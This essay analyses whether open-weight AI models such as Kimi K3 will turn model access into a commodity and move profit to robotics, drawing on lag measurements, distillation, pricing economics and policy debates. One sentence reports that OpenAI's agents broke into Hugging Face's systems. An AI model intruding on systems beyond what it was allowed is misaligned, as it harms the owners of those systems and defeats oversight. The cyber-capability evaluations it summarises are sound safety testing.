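# Whether language-model weights become a commodity while profit moves to robots

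## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they are expensive to train. Some companies keep their models on their own computers and sell access, while others put them online for anyone to download. By 2026 the strongest downloadable models came from China. Many investors, analysts and officials expect these free models to push the price of all general-purpose models down to the cost of running them. They think lasting profit will then come from machines that act in the physical world, especially robots.

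Large sums depend on whether this argument is right. In July 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, at nearly $1 trillion each, according to *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article. These valuations make sense only if general-purpose models keep earning far more than they cost to run.

### Terms

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run its weights, whether or not Moonshot also publishes its code and training data. Anthropic's Claude Fable is a closed model, which customers can reach only through Anthropic or its partners. Moonshot and Anthropic are model developers, companies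 that train general models. Inference providers, such as a firm that rents chips, downloads K3 and charges for its answers, run models for paying customers and often have trained none themselves.

Sellers charge for model use by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $15 from K3 and $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to technology analyst Ben Thompson's Stratechery essay *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*

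A commodity is a good whose suppliers are interchangeable to the buyer, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of producing one more unit. Copper is a standard example, because buyers don't care which mine it came from. Tokens are not interchangeable, as Thompson points out, because models differ in how many they need to reach an answer. K3 reportedly needs significantly more than Sol. If it needed twice as many, an answer would cost the same from either model, despite K3's lower price ($15 against Sol's $30). A finished job, such as a simple web application that either model can build, is a better candidate for a commodity.

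Suppliers of a commodity can still profit. The price settles near the costs of the most expensive supplier the market still needs, and suppliers with lower costs keep the difference. In Thompson's example, a supplier with costs of $10 a unit earns $10 on each one when the price is $20.

Serving margin and operating margin are easy to confuse. Serving cost is the cost of running a trained model for customers, excluding the cost of training it. Serving margin is the share of revenue left after serving cost, and operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including training and research. Suppose a developer collects $100 from customers and spends $40 on running its models and $75 on training, research and other operating costs. Its serving margin is 60% and its operating margin is minus 15%, so one newspaper could correctly report high margins and another a loss.

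### The four links

Taken apart, the argument is a chain:

1. Open-weight models come close to the best closed ones.
2. Customers can change supplier, so prices fall towards serving cost.
3. Developers then cannot recover what they spent on training.
4. Profit moves to the makers of robots and stays there.

Each link in the argument depends on the ones before it. If each has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 24% chance.

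Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that most corporate work, such as routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, does not need the smartest model available. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies could still earn most of the revenue, because the remaining queries could be priced much higher. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. At that ratio, and with queries of equal length, the remaining 5% would bring in over 70% of the revenue. The two companies' share therefore depends much more on whether the premium for the hardest work survives than on how many routine queries go elsewhere.

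Prices near serving cost would hurt developers because they would leave little to cover training. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays before it has any customers and which stays the same however many it gets. Investors used to see this cost as protection, since few newcomers could raise enough money to compete with the leading developers. A good model with free weights removes much of that protection, because an inference provider can enter the market without training a model.

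Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, uses airlines as a warning for model developers. Between 1945 and 2000 the world's airlines made cumulative net profits of $36 billion, a net margin of 0.8%, and in the following decade they lost more than that. Dubach takes the comparison from David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who applied it to renting out graphics chips, a much more uniform product than a model. Dubach thinks model developers are worse off than airlines because switching models takes two lines of code. But airlines on the same route usually sell much the same flight, while a developer with a new model may have a few months before any open model matches it.

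The claim that profit moves to robots is the step least supported by the rest of the argument. Even if model developers end up without profit, robot makers may not get it, because customers might keep the savings. Dubach accepts the argument up to this point but names chipmakers, cloud companies and sellers of specialised applications as the winners, and does not mention robots. In *Foundation Models Commoditize Robot Arms*, the research firm Sacra makes the opposite claim, that if one model can drive many kinds of robot arm, the arm is the replaceable part and the owner of the software takes most of the profit. Profit moves to robots only if cheap models raise what people will pay for robots and robot makers have something their competitors cannot copy.

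### Who has argued it

The best-known earlier version of the argument, which did not involve robots, is a memo titled "We Have No Moat" that circulated inside Google in April 2023. A moat is investors' word for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text the next month in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warning that it was one employee's opinion and that they did not agree with it. Fortune (2023) named the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer.

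Sernau was writing a few weeks after the weights of LLaMA, a model from Meta, leaked to the public at the beginning of March 2023. University groups and hobbyists started adapting it at once. Many used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, with update matrices up to several thousand times smaller than full retraining would need. By 3 April a group at Berkeley had produced Koala, a chatbot that cost $100 to train. Users who compared it with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau asked who would pay for a Google product with usage restrictions when a free, high-quality alternative had none.

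The $100 covered only the adaptation of a model that Meta had already paid to develop. Koala was good evidence that outsiders could improve a free model cheaply, but it didn't show who would pay for the next one. Sernau named Meta as the winner because everybody else was building on its design and it could put their improvements into its own products. So the memo already contained a version of the idea that cheap models enrich a company whose main business is something else.

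Hardware entered the argument two years later, on 22 March 2025, when Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, posted a thread about why Chinese companies were releasing so many free models. He argued that China gives AI software away because it earns its money on AI-enabled hardware. If so, a collapse in software profits would hurt American companies and cost China little. Srinivasan presents this as an inference about China's motives. His claim also covers much more than robots, including cars, drones and smart homes. If free models made Chinese cars more profitable but humanoid robots never made money, Srinivasan would be right and the robot version of the argument would be wrong.

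McCormick and D'Amico stated that robot version most clearly in *The Electric Slide* (August 2025). They divide what goes into any product into energy, intelligence and action (the ability to move matter). China is strong in energy and action, making 75% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and 90% of the neodymium magnets that go into electric motors. Intelligence is a complement to both, which means they become more valuable as it gets cheaper, so China should benefit if it becomes abundant. A robot with a "commoditized brain", they write, may capture more of the profit than the brains themselves, and they think this is more likely if open models get good enough. A US congressional commission has since set out the industrial side of the case in a paper called *Two Loops*.

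Supporters of the argument also often cite the Chinese president's speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI "is moving from the digital world into the physical world" and, in the next sentence, called on delegates to encourage open source and sharing. Thompson reads this as an explicit link between the two ideas and calls the strategy behind it obvious, which seems too strong. Xi did not say that either idea serves the other, and he mentioned neither robots nor profits. The speech is consistent with Srinivasan's inference, but it is equally consistent with a government that wants AI used everywhere and wants to appear generous abroad.

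Some people who make the argument also have something to sell. ETF Trends (2026) recommended robotics funds and assured investors that robotics captures value whichever software models win. That claim is so broad that nothing in the market for models could count against it.

How companies spend their own money is better evidence. Zhou (2026), in *The Chip Squeeze Is Real. So Is the Strategic Bet*, describes news reports from early December 2026 that three Chinese model developers, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were recruiting for embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Firms known for giving models away are apparently looking for income in robots. But one of the two reasons Zhou gives for the move is that American chips have become harder to get and the race to build ever-larger language models harder to afford. A company short of chips might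 turn to robots even if it didn't expect much profit there.

### The opposing view

The usual reply is that a developer can survive even though each of its models loses value quickly. Nicolas (2026) bases this reply on timing in *The moat is moot*. Open models have trailed closed ones by three to four months, but Anthropic and OpenAI release new leading models at a median interval of eight weeks, so by the time an open model matches one of theirs, a newer one is on sale. Buyers seem willing to pay for the lead. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, a token from a closed model cost 4.3 times as much as one from an open model in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October, although both had become cheaper. These are averages over very different models, and the ratio would also widen if users of open models moved to smaller ones. Still, the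 price gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers see no difference between open and closed models.

Nicolas also cites readings of Anthropic's prospectus that put its gross margin between 65% and 85%, depending on how one counts payments to cloud partners and the computing used by free users. Gross margin is close to serving margin, so even the low figure means that Anthropic's prices are well above the cost of running its models, which counts against the second link. Gross margin excludes the cost of training, so it cannot settle the third link.

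Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested treating each model as a separate business. If a developer trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, that model has paid for itself, even if the company reports a loss in 2024 because it is already paying for a larger successor. Dubach argues in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the developer can never stop training new models, because once it skips a generation, open models offer the same thing for much less. Each model may be profitable on paper while the proceeds always go into the next one, and shareholders have to hope that the series eventually earns more than it costs.

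Other defenders put less weight on the pace of releases. Thompson argues in Stratechery that OpenAI and Anthropic probably have among the lowest costs for a given level of ability, which would let them profit even in a commodity market. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but predicts that customers will stay anyway because Anthropic's coding tool is so deeply integrated into their working systems that changing the model does not displace it.

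### Model, developer and country

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a particular model becomes a commodity, which is settled within months. K3 becomes one once several other models can do the same jobs and buyers choose between them on price. Another is whether its developer becomes unprofitable, which depends on the whole series of models, what each costs to run, and what else the company sells.

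Nvidia, the American chipmaker, releases a family of open models called Nemotron. It can afford to offer them cheaply because its main aim is to sell more chips, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Nvidia could therefore count it a success if models became a commodity. Srinivasan ascribes the same logic to China, with robots in place of chips.

A country's gain is separate from its model developers' profit. A government might be content for those developers to earn nothing if its factories and carmakers got cheap software or a rival country's companies lost their profits. Thompson counts both among China's likely motives. But some of these gains can go to other countries. In *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, Wu (2026), a director at a Hong Kong venture capital firm, contrasts open models with solar panels, batteries and electric cars.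 China's lead in those goods lasted because the supply chain stayed in China, along with everything manufacturers learned by running it. A downloaded model runs on other people's chips and is trained further on their data, and much of the improvement belongs to whoever adapted it.

An American robot maker can therefore download K3 as easily as a Chinese one. If China gains more than other countries from cheap models, the reason must be its machines and the factories that build them. Even then, an investor would not know which robot maker will earn money, or whether any will. Wu says China came to lead in solar panels and batteries by cutting costs, moving fast and accepting thinner margins, a precedent that casts doubt on the prediction that profit will move to robots.

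## How open-weight models catch up with closed ones

The argument starts with the claim that open-weight models come close to the best closed ones. The companies that publish them have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The companies that are catching up make up for part of this gap by spending less on each step.

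### What followers save

A developer that is catching up already knows what works, because other developers publish many of their designs and training methods, researchers change jobs, and a new product shows competitors that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other developers had their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its reasoning model R1, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1.

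Published methods let followers avoid many failed experiments, but not all of them. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Even if a follower understood a new method the day it was published, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders also read the followers' papers, so DeepSeek's inventions save Anthropic money.

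Starting from another developer's weights saves more, because the borrower can skip pre-training, the expensive stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The Berkeley group did this when it built Koala on Meta's LLaMA. Later training can greatly improve an old base. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) recounts that when Z.ai released the model in August 2026, it said that the base was the same as GLM-5.2's and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. GLM-5.2 was already free to download, so any company with enough chips and skill could have attempted something similar. But borrowers depend on another developer for the next base, and they rarely get what they would need to build one. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open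 source requires.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets worked solutions without paying for the research that made them possible. DeepSeek used its own R1 to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9%.

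Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated the charge against Moonshot in summer 2026, according to The Decoder. Epoch guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and to reason well across many settings, a model still has to learn through its own trial and error. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, distillation mainly shortens the last stretch, from a strong model to a nearly leading one. It cannot make a follower's model better than the one it learns from,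 except perhaps in narrow areas. But whenever the leader sells a model widely, competitors can use it to train their own.

The computing needed to reach a given level also keeps falling. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, after training that took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 at the end of 2024 with less than a sixth of that computing, according to Epoch AI's data. In January 2026, five months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the computing, though Epoch's estimate of the computing used for GPT-5 is speculative. These reductions include whatever computing the followers saved by copying and distilling.

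Cheaper training helps every developer, so a leader with ten times the chips can still put ten times the computing into its next model. Epoch wrote in its April essay that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls kept Chinese companies from getting the best chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said the gap might be widening.

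### Measuring the lag in months

To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and Epoch averages the daily figures.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). If an open model must outscore a closed one to count as level, K2.6 was five months behind at release. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, widening the gap in points but barely changing the gap in months.

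Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. Its main figure counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this rule, open models lagged by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, or 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the lag to six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly. Mozilla, using Epoch's data, reported that the gap had fallen to five points by 1 September.

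The lag of about seven months that some accounts give probably comes from another Epoch analysis, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. It compares countries rather than open and closed models, and its average goes back to 2023. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading open models early in that period were almost always Meta's, so the best Chinese model could have been further behind than the best open one. Epoch has also found lags of about seven months in particular skills, such as reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

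### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag more simply, with a different index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the same score. The table gives the results in months. GLM-5.2's lag comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which used Artificial Analysis's main index. The December figures for older models are counted forward from the closed model each had matched.

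| Model | Weights public | Behind at release | Behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | about 27 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 3.4 | about 9 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 3.1 | about 7 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | at least 4.2 | at least 5.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

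R1 matched OpenAI's September 2024 preview of o1, and its release alarmed investors but otherwise had little commercial effect. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. They write that people do use GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 for such work. These models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (multi-step jobs that a model carries out by itself) that took Anthropic's annual revenue rate past $65 billion. This change matters more to the argument about prices than anything in the table, where K3 was only about a month closer to the closed models than R1 was.

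Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models differ. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Kimi K3 caused the most excitement. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. By Raschka's count, though, K3 only matched GPT-5.5, the best closed model when OpenAI released it on 23 April. If Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as promised, they came out about three months after GPT-5.5.

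Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. The model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By December, the most capable US open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which only matched Fable 5 from June. Muse Spark Open must therefore have been at least as far behind as Ergo.

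Eight days after Meta's release, Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top before. It did not stay that close. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used with 368, ahead of K3.1 Pro with 337 and Ergo with 323.

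Open-weight models become outdated as fast as closed ones. K3 was about three months behind closed models when its weights came out and about seven months behind by December. If open-weight developers stopped releasing new models, the competitive pressure on closed ones would fade within a year or so.

### Unfamiliar tests and long tasks

Most of these lags are measured on benchmarks, standard tests that developers can study in advance. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models train harder for the public ones. CAISI found an example in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from April 2026. V4 was about as good as closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but it was eight months behind on the ones CAISI chose before seeing any results.

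V4 trailed GPT-5.5 mostly on unfamiliar work. V4 scored 90% on a public set of hard science questions and 97% on a public mathematics test, while GPT-5.5 scored 96% and 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Bad hosting can lower an open model's scores, but it probably doesn't explain this gap, because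 CAISI ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

The gap is often wider on long tasks, because a model that makes slightly more mistakes has more chances to go wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cybersecurity tasks, a lag of four months. On long ones it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. This was still an improvement on the six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025, as Import AI (2026) reported.

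The clearest comparison is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and two closed models had finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. In a separate test, models had to write working attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

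Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios contrasted that estimate with K3's release ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. The institutes' results don't contradict Amodei, because a model can beat Fable 5 at building web pages and still be far behind in breaking into networks. By October the leading open model in cyber skills, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

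Cybersecurity may be an unusually bad area for open models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, analyzed data on time horizons from the research group METR and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. The horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model of the same date would have a horizon of about 7. Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, but trends this short are a weak basis for a forecast.

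All these comparisons leave out models that leading developers have not released, so the true technical gap is larger than the measured one. Epoch's database, for instance, lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased, with no score. An unreleased model doesn't support prices directly, because customers can't buy it, but competitors can't distil it either. A developer could lengthen its lead by keeping its strongest model private and using it to improve the ones it sells.

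### Will the releases continue?

A developer that publishes its weights loses sales to inference providers. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, asked what it gets in return. In their economic model a developer first chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale that ends at 1 for fully open. Companies that build applications then decide which model to use. What they expect to gain from it depends on its quality *q*, its openness *O* and the cost of using it *p*:

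expected gain = *Aq* + *βO* + *γqO* + *αp* + other factors

For an open model, *p* is mainly the cost of chips. The term *γqO* lets openness count for more, or less, when the model is better. Models with a higher total attract a larger share of builders, who adapt them and produce data and applications. Each developer uses what it learns to improve its next model, which attracts more builders.

Using data from Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open models, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. If a release cost a developer $100 million in lost sales, it would bring back less than $50 million immediately, and the developer would need better future models to recover the rest.

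The estimate doesn't show that they will. Jamison and Yu assume that developers choose sensibly, set the costs of openness so that the model reproduces what developers did, and then work out how much future benefit would justify openness. In this analysis, a company that released weights for prestige or to please its government would probably look like one with high hopes for its next model. Jamison and Yu also cite Habibi (2025), who found that the incentive to release weights may weaken as a model catches up with the frontier.

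Meta fits that pattern. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open source was the way forward for AI, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it launched in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In August the company announced a return to open weights with a small model called Glimmer and an essay by Zuckerberg (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October, six months after the original, under a licence with commercial limits. Meta is keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, said the company generally holds back its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). He still expects open models to dominate and wants their development centred in the United States.

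Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, and offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. But Baidu moved towards open releases after R1, and Moonshot is a strong counterexample to Habibi. K3.1 Pro was close to the top of the rankings, but Moonshot still published its weights within two weeks (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

Governments could also interrupt the supply of open models. People who want restrictions point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. In October Epoch showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Opponents of restrictions reply that defenders need these models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself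 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately lobbied Washington for help against large-scale distillation.

Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. By October, however, federal agencies were no longer allowed to use DeepSeek. Tougher action against distillation seems more likely than a general ban. Sequoia Capital expects such action to make copying slower and more expensive for Chinese developers, but not to stop it. If Chinese models were banned, American companies could still use American open models. By Raschka's December figures, their best free option would then be six months behind the leading closed models instead of three.

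## How the price of using a model is set

Suppose three inference providers sell access to Kimi K3, and running the model costs them $2.00, $2.20 and $3.00 per million tokens. Buyers get the same model from all three, so they choose the lowest price. If the two cheaper providers have enough chips to serve everyone, the price settles at about $2.20 and the third provider stops selling the model. The cheapest provider keeps 20 cents per million tokens, and none of the money goes towards training. If demand grows until buyers need all three providers, the price rises to about $3.00. A shortage of chips can therefore make an open model more expensive even when providers compete.

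Real hosts aren't perfectly interchangeable, since some are faster or more reliable. But they have to undercut each other, which the sellers of a closed model apparently do not. On 18 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens whether bought from OpenAI, Amazon or Microsoft, according to ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Presumably Amazon and Microsoft resell the model on terms that OpenAI sets.

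### The premium for a better model

OpenAI still can't charge whatever it likes, because customers can use an open model instead. The most a closed model can cost is

*p* = *c* + *d*

where *p* is the closed model's price for a job, *c* is the open model's price for the same job, and *d* is what the buyer would pay for the difference in quality.

Suppose a company uses a model to fix software faults and pays an engineer $20 to fix each one the model can't. An open model costs $1 per attempt and fixes 80 faults out of 100, while a closed model fixes 95. The closed model's 15 fewer failures save the company an average of $3 per attempt, so *d* is $3 and the company would pay up to $4 per attempt for the closed model. At that price, if each attempt costs the developer $1.50 to run, the developer has $2.50 left for training and everything else. The table shows what happens as open models improve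 and the closed one stays the same.

| Open model fixes | *d* | Highest price of the closed model | Left after serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| 90 of 100 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 93 of 100 | $0.40 | $1.40 | −$0.10 |

When the open model goes from 80 to 90, the closed model's price halves and its developer's margin after serving costs falls by four-fifths. At 93, the developer loses money on every attempt, even though its model is still better.

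A new closed model that fixed 99 faults would raise the highest price to $2.20. But no model can fix more than 100, so against an open model that fixes 93, *d* cannot exceed $1.40 on this job. Sellers can charge large premiums only for work that open models often get wrong, or to customers for whom mistakes are expensive. If each failure cost a bank $200 instead of $20, the bank would pay ten times as much for the same difference in quality. For some buyers, *d* could be negative. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own computers might prefer a slightly worse model that it can run there.

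Since *d* varies so much, developers charge different customers different prices. Anthropic charges double for a version of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Pricing*, customers who can wait for their answers get a 50% discount on most of its models, and large customers can negotiate their own terms.

The formula gives only the highest possible price, and competition from another closed model can push the price well below it. If a competitor's closed model also fixed 95 faults and cost $2.50, nobody would pay $4, even if open models still fixed only 80. If chips were plentiful, competition between two equally good closed models could bring the price down to serving cost, even without competition from open models.

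OpenAI twice lost the premium it charged for an early reasoning model, first to an open competitor and then to a closed one. It charged $15 per million input tokens for o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek offered R1, an open model that was about as good, for $0.55. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) concludes that o1's price reflected market power and not the cost of running it, though that assumes DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss. Within a few months OpenAI had a better model, o3, and charged $10 for it. Then Google came close to o3's performance with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, at a quarter of the price, and in June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. The Chinese technology writer 心怡 describes the o3 episode in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), whose title means "the greater the capital spending, the shorter the lead".

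### Prices from 2020 to 2026

Du, an economist at Wuhan University, tried to measure how fast prices fall in general. The study combines the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on 28 March 2026, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 prices from past releases that Du compiled by hand. Du sorted the past releases into three tiers and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ · e^(−λ*t*)

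Here *P*₀ is the starting price, *t* is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The price halves every ln 2 / λ years.

| Tier (price per million input tokens) | Prices in sample | Half-life | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (under $0.50) | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle ($0.50 to $5) | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship (over $5) | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Prices in the two lower tiers took less time to halve than the two years Moore's law would suggest for computing. The curve fitted to flagship prices explains almost none of their variation, so Du concludes that they have not declined steadily.

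Du's half-lives are too uncertain to use in a forecast, because even the best of these curves leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The tiers are a bigger problem because Du defines them by price. A leading model that becomes cheap drops out of the flagship group, so the average flagship price can't fall below $5 however strong competition gets. Du also applies the rule inconsistently. The study's example of decline in the middle tier is OpenAI's path from GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025, but a $30 model is a flagship by Du's definition. If Du had counted that path as a series of flagships, flagship prices would have fallen quickly.

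Du attributes almost all of the fall in costs to better software and model designs, and almost none to cheaper chips. But the study uses data on what developers charged, not what they spent to run their models, so a developer that accepted a lower profit margin would look as if it had become more efficient.

The study also found that the market has become less concentrated. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal suppliers score 2,000. By Du's estimate, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share shrank from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's grew from nothing to 13%. Du had no sales data and estimated these shares indirectly. The four largest suppliers still had 81% of the market, so it remained much more concentrated than a typical commodity market.

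### Falling and steady prices

The price of a given level of AI ability can fall while the price of new top models stays high. In February 2025 Google sold Gemini 2.0 Flash for $0.10 per million input tokens. Less than two years earlier, GPT-4 had cost $30, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on most benchmarks, so the price of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen at least 300-fold. In the same month OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, a new top model, at $75.

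People who say that AI is getting cheaper usually mean the price of a fixed level of ability. That price falls steeply because several developers soon reach the same level, which eliminates *d*, and because better software and smaller models reduce *c*. Those who say prices are holding up usually mean the price of the best model on sale, which developers keep replacing with a better one. Leading models have also become cheaper. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens in June 2026, a third of GPT-4's launch price three years earlier.

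Customers' bills can rise even as both prices fall, because people use more tokens. Agents use a lot of tokens because they plan, call other programs, check the results and try again. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose 68-fold, from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, though part of that increase is OpenRouter's own growth.

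### List prices in late 2026

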